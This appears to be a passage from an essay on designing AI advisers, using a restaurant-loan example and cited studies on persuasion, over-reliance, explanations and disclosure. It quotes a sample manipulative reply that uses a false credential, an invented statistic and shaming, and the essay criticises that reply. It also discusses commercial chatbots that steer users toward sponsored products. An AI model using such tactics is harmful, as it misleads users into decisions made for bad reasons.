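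EU law and the developers' rules treat one-sided arguments differently. Under EU law, whether an omission is illegal depends partly on how much the user stands to lose, so the same omission could be illegal for a £10,000 loan and legal for a £50 one. Under the developers' rules, whether a one-sided argument is allowed depends on whose side the model is arguing and whether the user knows that.

None of the eight tactics covers omitting information. Akbulut and colleagues also gave one-sided information to every group, including the people who only read cards, so their comparisons can't show the effect of one-sidedness. An advocate could omit the one-in-five risk from every conversation about the loan and still have every conversation scored as free of manipulation.

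## Choices in designing an AI adviser

An AI adviser could avoid every tactic on Google DeepMind's list and still give bad advice, so its designers need an aim as well as prohibitions. A reasonable aim is to help users choose what best serves their own goals once they know the relevant facts. For example, a user who can spare £10,000 and cares more about a friend than about getting the money back may be right to lend it to that friend.

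Persuasion scores measure how much people change their minds, not whether they should. Satisfaction scores don't measure that either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser or another person, or got no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations were much the same in all three groups.

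People can follow advice without benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice. Their well-being had changed no more than that of the control group. The advice may still have been good, since a good decision about a job may take longer than three weeks to make someone happier, but a company couldn't use the 75.6% as evidence of that.

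*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) notes that research on reliance mostly uses questions with objective answers, whereas everyday decisions depend on personal trade-offs. Researchers can partly address this by setting some requirements in advance, such as "I need the money back by June", and checking whether the final choice meets them.

### Reasons and sources

An AI adviser should include a claim only if it could change the user's decision or help them check the answer, whereas an advocate gains by making more claims. The resulting short reply may omit a fact that would have mattered to the user, so the adviser should offer more detail on request.

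Adding analysis doesn't reliably help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that LLM-written analysis of an AI model's predictions made no significant difference to people's accuracy or reliance. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more suggestions relative to their length. They didn't randomly vary the rate of suggestions, but if a higher rate was the cause, it would presumably make people more likely to follow bad advice too.

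*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and source links separately. 308 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI. The AI was right half the time and had no instructions to persuade them. The last column averages the accuracy figures for right and wrong AI answers.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
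|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, while links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. With links, people spent about 11 seconds longer on a question when the AI was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. The linked pages were real and relevant, so the test was favourable to links. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be a problem if the links didn't support the answer.

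Quoting the relevant passage from a source may work better than linking to the page. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI-generated answers did about as well with retrieved passages as with the full document, and worked faster. An LLM's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also saved time, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate.

Explanations can still help if they include the working. One wrong answer in the 2025 experiment claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself like this, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so other differences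 between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Even so, an adviser on the loan should write "£15,000 minus £10,000 leaves £5,000", and not just "this would strain your finances", because the user can check the subtraction.

### Giving the strongest opposing case

Hearing both sides protects people from a one-sided advocate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 assigned to opposite sides. When people instead questioned a single AI arguing for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not far above guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment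 of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one advocate.

The advantage of two-sided answers may disappear when the alternative is an adviser that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of their questions correctly, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of the 192 participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Two-sided answers had to beat a much better alternative here, because blindly following this model would have made participants right three-quarters of the time, whereas someone who blindly follows an advocate assigned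 a side at random is right half the time.

Some designers omit the recommendation altogether. The "evaluative AI" approach, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes to Miller, gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the user. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendations with evidence that people explored for themselves, in an experiment with 290 participants. Overall performance was similar under both designs, but people reached their decisions differently.

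For most questions, a sensible compromise is for the adviser to recommend an option, give the best true argument against it, and explain what would make that argument strong enough to change the recommendation. The user then has a little more to read and will sometimes reject good advice as a result. The adviser shouldn't invent a respectable case for a false factual claim just to present an opposing view.

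### Asking users to think first

Designers can have users commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. Such steps are called cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. In 2021 experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

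Forcing has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The interventions worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that forcing can even make people defer more to a machine, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts.

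Whether an AI adviser should give its view first or ask for the user's reasons first may depend on how much time the user has. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who worked alone at first wrote better essays than those who had an LLM from the start. With ten minutes, those who had the LLM from the start did better. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed, so users may not notice which arrangement suits them. An adviser could therefore give its view first to someone with a friend waiting on the phone for an answer, and ask for the user's own reasons first when the decision is about a lease that isn't due for a month.

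Prompts to reconsider after an answer have less support. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people could challenge ChatGPT with messages such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell.

An adviser can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict. Rather than say that a loan is too risky, it might ask, "How would you pay the rent if you lost your job in March?" *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people judged claims better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflective questions didn't consistently make users more satisfied, and suggests they may somewhat reduce trust in the system. That reduction is good if the trust was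 undeserved, but a company watching its satisfaction scores might remove the questions.

Clarifying questions, which an adviser asks before answering, have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or arranging the installation of a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Of the three replies each person received, one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

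| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a reply with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more correct replies, which was partly justified because the assistant had fitted those replies to their preferences. But they accepted more replies that broke their own requirements too. They accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was in another part. For example, people who had said how they wanted a lock installed may have assumed that the reply met that requirement.

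An adviser on the loan still has to ask about income and other savings, because it can't give good advice without knowing them. It can limit the harm by repeating the user's requirements next to its recommendation: "You said you need the money back by June. His plan repays you in two years, so it doesn't meet that." This experiment didn't test whether such a reminder works.

Users should also be able to remain undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect of a more reliable system is unknown. In the loan case, an adviser should list "Wait until you've seen his accounts" with the other options.

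### Feelings, credentials and tone

An adviser can acknowledge a user's feeling without endorsing the conclusion they draw from it. If a friend has asked the user for a loan, the adviser can say that it's hard to refuse a friend, which is true whether or not the user should refuse. It can also mention a real risk, such as the effect of an unpaid debt on the friendship, so that the user can weigh it. It should describe the risk no more vividly than its likelihood warrants and say what the user can do about it. It should never keep a user anxious or guilty to get agreement, because those feelings would then depend on what the adviser wants and not on the facts. This restraint may make some good advice less persuasive.

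An adviser also shouldn't claim credentials or experience it doesn't have. Its confidence should match its measured accuracy on the kind of question asked, since hedging everything is nearly as unhelpful as hedging nothing. Developers therefore need to test arithmetic, tax law and business forecasts separately, which is expensive but lets the system be firm about a £5,000 figure while staying tentative about a restaurant's prospects.

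An AI adviser should disclose whose interests it serves, as well as that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. They also found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect.

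Disclosure doesn't make a sponsored adviser harmless, however. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that, after learning that a chatbot would promote certain products, more than half of participants still chose one of them. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, without arguing for them, 26.8% chose one. A company that earns commission on loans should therefore not give its adviser a sales target and rely on a notice to protect users, even though it will lose commission without the target.

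Selective warmth seems safer than warmth throughout, and an adviser would lose little persuasive power by it. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) found no significant overall effect of an AI's tone on people's responses to film recommendations. The adviser should be warm when it discusses the user's situation, and should correct a mistake before softening the correction. If the user believes that the law makes restaurants repay friends first, "That's a thoughtful point, though it can vary" doesn't correct the mistake. A better reply is "That isn't right. A friend with an unsecured loan is usually repaid after the bank. It's an easy mistake to make, and it matters here because you might get nothing back."

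### Three replies about the restaurant loan

Suppose the user writes that they have £15,000, spend £2,000 a month and would like to lend a friend £10,000 for two years. The friend is opening a restaurant, ran a café for six years and has repaid every loan so far. The user is afraid that a refusal will hurt him. This reply could well persuade them not to lend:

> As a financial planner with twenty years' experience, I've seen this end in disaster every time. Nine out of ten restaurants close in their first year. How would you feel if you couldn't pay your rent and he ignored your calls? If you had any respect for yourself, you'd say no today.

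The credential is false and the statistic is invented. The imagined scene presents one bad outcome as certain, and the last sentence uses shame to rush the decision. Refusing may still be the right choice, but the user would be making it for bad reasons and couldn't tell whether new facts should change it.

The next reply has none of these faults:

> Lending money to a friend is a personal decision that depends on your finances, your goals and how comfortable you are with risk. It could strengthen your friendship or strain it. You may wish to speak to a professional.

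The reply is also useless, because it would read the same whether the user had £500 or £5 million. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* argues that high-stakes advice should use suitable sources, match the user's circumstances and suggest steps they can take safely. This reply cites no sources, doesn't use the user's figures and suggests nothing more specific than speaking to a professional.

A good reply runs down the left-hand column of the following table.

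| Reply | Appeal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't lend the full £10,000 on what you've told me." | Perceived character | Gives an honest view and shows that it depends on limited information |
| "You'd have £5,000 left, which is two and a half months of spending." | Reasoned argument | Gives the main reason in a form the user can check |
| "The best case for lending is that he ran a café for six years and has always repaid his loans. That's good evidence about him, but it doesn't tell you whether this restaurant will have cash to spare." | Reasoned argument | Gives the strongest opposing case and its limit |
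| "I don't know how likely the restaurant is to fail. Ask him for his cash forecast and a list of his other debts." | Perceived character | Admits ignorance and points to better evidence |
| "You're worried that saying no will hurt him, and it might. A loan he can't repay could hurt the friendship too." | Emotional appeal | Acknowledges the fear and names a real stake on each side |
| "Lending £2,000 would leave you with £13,000, or six and a half months." | Reasoned argument | Offers a safer way to help |
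| "Do you have other money you could get at quickly? And could you live with never being repaid? Either answer could change my advice." | Perceived character | Shows goodwill by letting the user's circumstances and values count |

The reply takes longer to read than "Don't lend it". It gives the recommendation and its main reason first because a user in a hurry may stop after the first two sentences. It also requires the user to ask the friend for documents that the friend may not want to show.

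### When the adviser expects serious harm

Suppose the user has no other money, understands the reply and still intends to lend the full amount tonight. The adviser could accept this or press harder by repeating its warning, using stronger language or refusing to change the subject.

One argument for pressing a warning is that users may skim a mild one. If the harm is severe and hard to reverse, they may later wish the adviser had insisted, as they might with a friend. Training on users' approval also tends to make models too agreeable, so a designer may need to correct for this. Firmness may also be effective. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes research by Ruijten in which a dominant AI system was more persuasive than a less dominant one, though people liked it less.

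But the adviser knows only what the user has typed. The friend may have paid for the user's mother's care, and the user may regard the loan as a debt of honour. The adviser may also be wrongly confident, and a widely used system would repeat the same mistake with thousands of people. Pressure may also work best on vulnerable people. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that LLM counterarguments could reverse people's judgments about moral dilemmas, and suggests that older adults with lower cognitive functioning may be more susceptible.

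Pressure is also a blunt instrument compared with a reason. Imagine 100 users who intend to make such a loan. It would seriously harm 80 of them, while the other 20 have savings they haven't mentioned. The adviser explains that the loan would leave them unable to cover three months without work. Half of the 80 see that this is true of them and stop. The 20 see that it isn't true of them and go ahead. The adviser then presses everyone who still intends to lend, and a quarter of them give in:

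Reason: 40 harmful loans stopped, 0 good loans stopped

Pressure: 10 harmful loans stopped, 5 good loans stopped

Pressing might still be worthwhile on these invented figures, since ten people avoid serious harm and five only miss a chance to help a friend. The case against pressing therefore also depends on the wrong done to people who give in without seeing a reason to, and on the risk that users will stop telling the adviser about decisions it might advise against.

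There is some evidence that an AI adviser seldom needs to pressure people into following its advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 62% of people with the most severe problems said they had followed GPT-4o's advice after one ordinary conversation, and more than 60% followed high-stakes advice. Those participants had agreed to discuss a problem, so they may have been more willing to listen than someone who has already made up their mind. Good reasons also seem to matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

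An AI adviser should probably urge a pause before it urges a particular decision. Suppose the friend's request came by text from a new number, with unfamiliar bank details. The adviser should write, "Don't send the money yet. Ring him on the number you already have." It can be blunt and say this twice, because a phone call takes five minutes and money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. If the call confirms that the friend did ask, the adviser no longer has a reason to insist.

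An adviser may correct a factual mistake each time the user repeats it. It may also ask the user to explain in their own words what would happen if the friend never repaid the loan, to check that they understand the warning. Once they clearly understand, the adviser should stop arguing and help them limit the damage, for example by lending in instalments or putting the terms in writing. It is wrong to exaggerate the danger or make the user feel guilty, however sure the adviser is. Decisions that threaten someone's life raise further questions, such as whether to call for help, and the adviser can't resolve these by wording its warning more firmly.

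### A test plan

To find out whether a new design helps, a company could randomly assign 2,000 people to four equal groups. One group would decide without an adviser, and another would use the current adviser. A third would use a version that gives the strongest opposing case, and the fourth would use one that asks for the user's own judgment first. Testing the two changes separately would show which mattered.

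Each person would make eight everyday decisions, with requirements fixed in advance and some room for preference, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The advice would be right in six cases and break a requirement in two, in random order. Participants would know that the adviser can be wrong but not how often. Researchers would pay them for choices that meet the requirements, and would record these results separately:

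| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Whether the design makes people reject good advice |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Over-reliance |
| Changes from wrong to right, and from right to wrong | Whether the adviser caused the improvement or the mistake |
| Time, effort and people who give up | The burden on users |
| Satisfaction and trust | Whether people would choose to use it, but not whether it helps them |

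To measure changes of mind, the researchers would have to ask some participants for an answer before showing them the advice, but answering first is itself one of the interventions. They could ask for this first answer in only a random half of the cases. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) counted changes in both directions. Its participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, but that net gain could hide many harmful changes.

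With 500 people per group and two pieces of wrong advice per person, each of the three groups with an adviser has 1,000 chances to accept a mistake. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these groups would be at most √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000), or 2.2 percentage points. It would be somewhat larger in practice because each person answers twice. The test could therefore detect a seven- or eight-point fall in over-reliance fairly reliably, but not a two-point fall.

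Other experiments suggest refinements. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) withheld advice on one of each clinician's four cases and compared the clinicians' decisions with the results of always following the AI. The same comparison would show whether users add anything to the adviser's judgment. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students four sound and four flawed suggestions about their writing and made some of them justify each choice in writing. Requiring a written justification could be another version to test. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) randomly chose which tasks the AI declined to advise on, to separate people's reactions to an adviser that sometimes gives no advice from any improvement in its accuracy.

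Invented decisions can't show whether people are glad of their choices later, so the company should also run a trial with volunteers facing real decisions. Before the conversation, they would write down what matters most to them and what they would most regret. Three months later, researchers would ask what they had done and, where possible, check it against a record such as a signed loan agreement. Judges who don't know which version of the adviser each person used would assess how well the choice fitted those priorities, given what the person could have known at the time, so that a reckless loan that happened to be repaid wouldn't count as a success. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of its participants for two to three weeks. A longer study would probably lose more, and should report how many left each group, because people who regret following the advice may be the least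 willing to answer.
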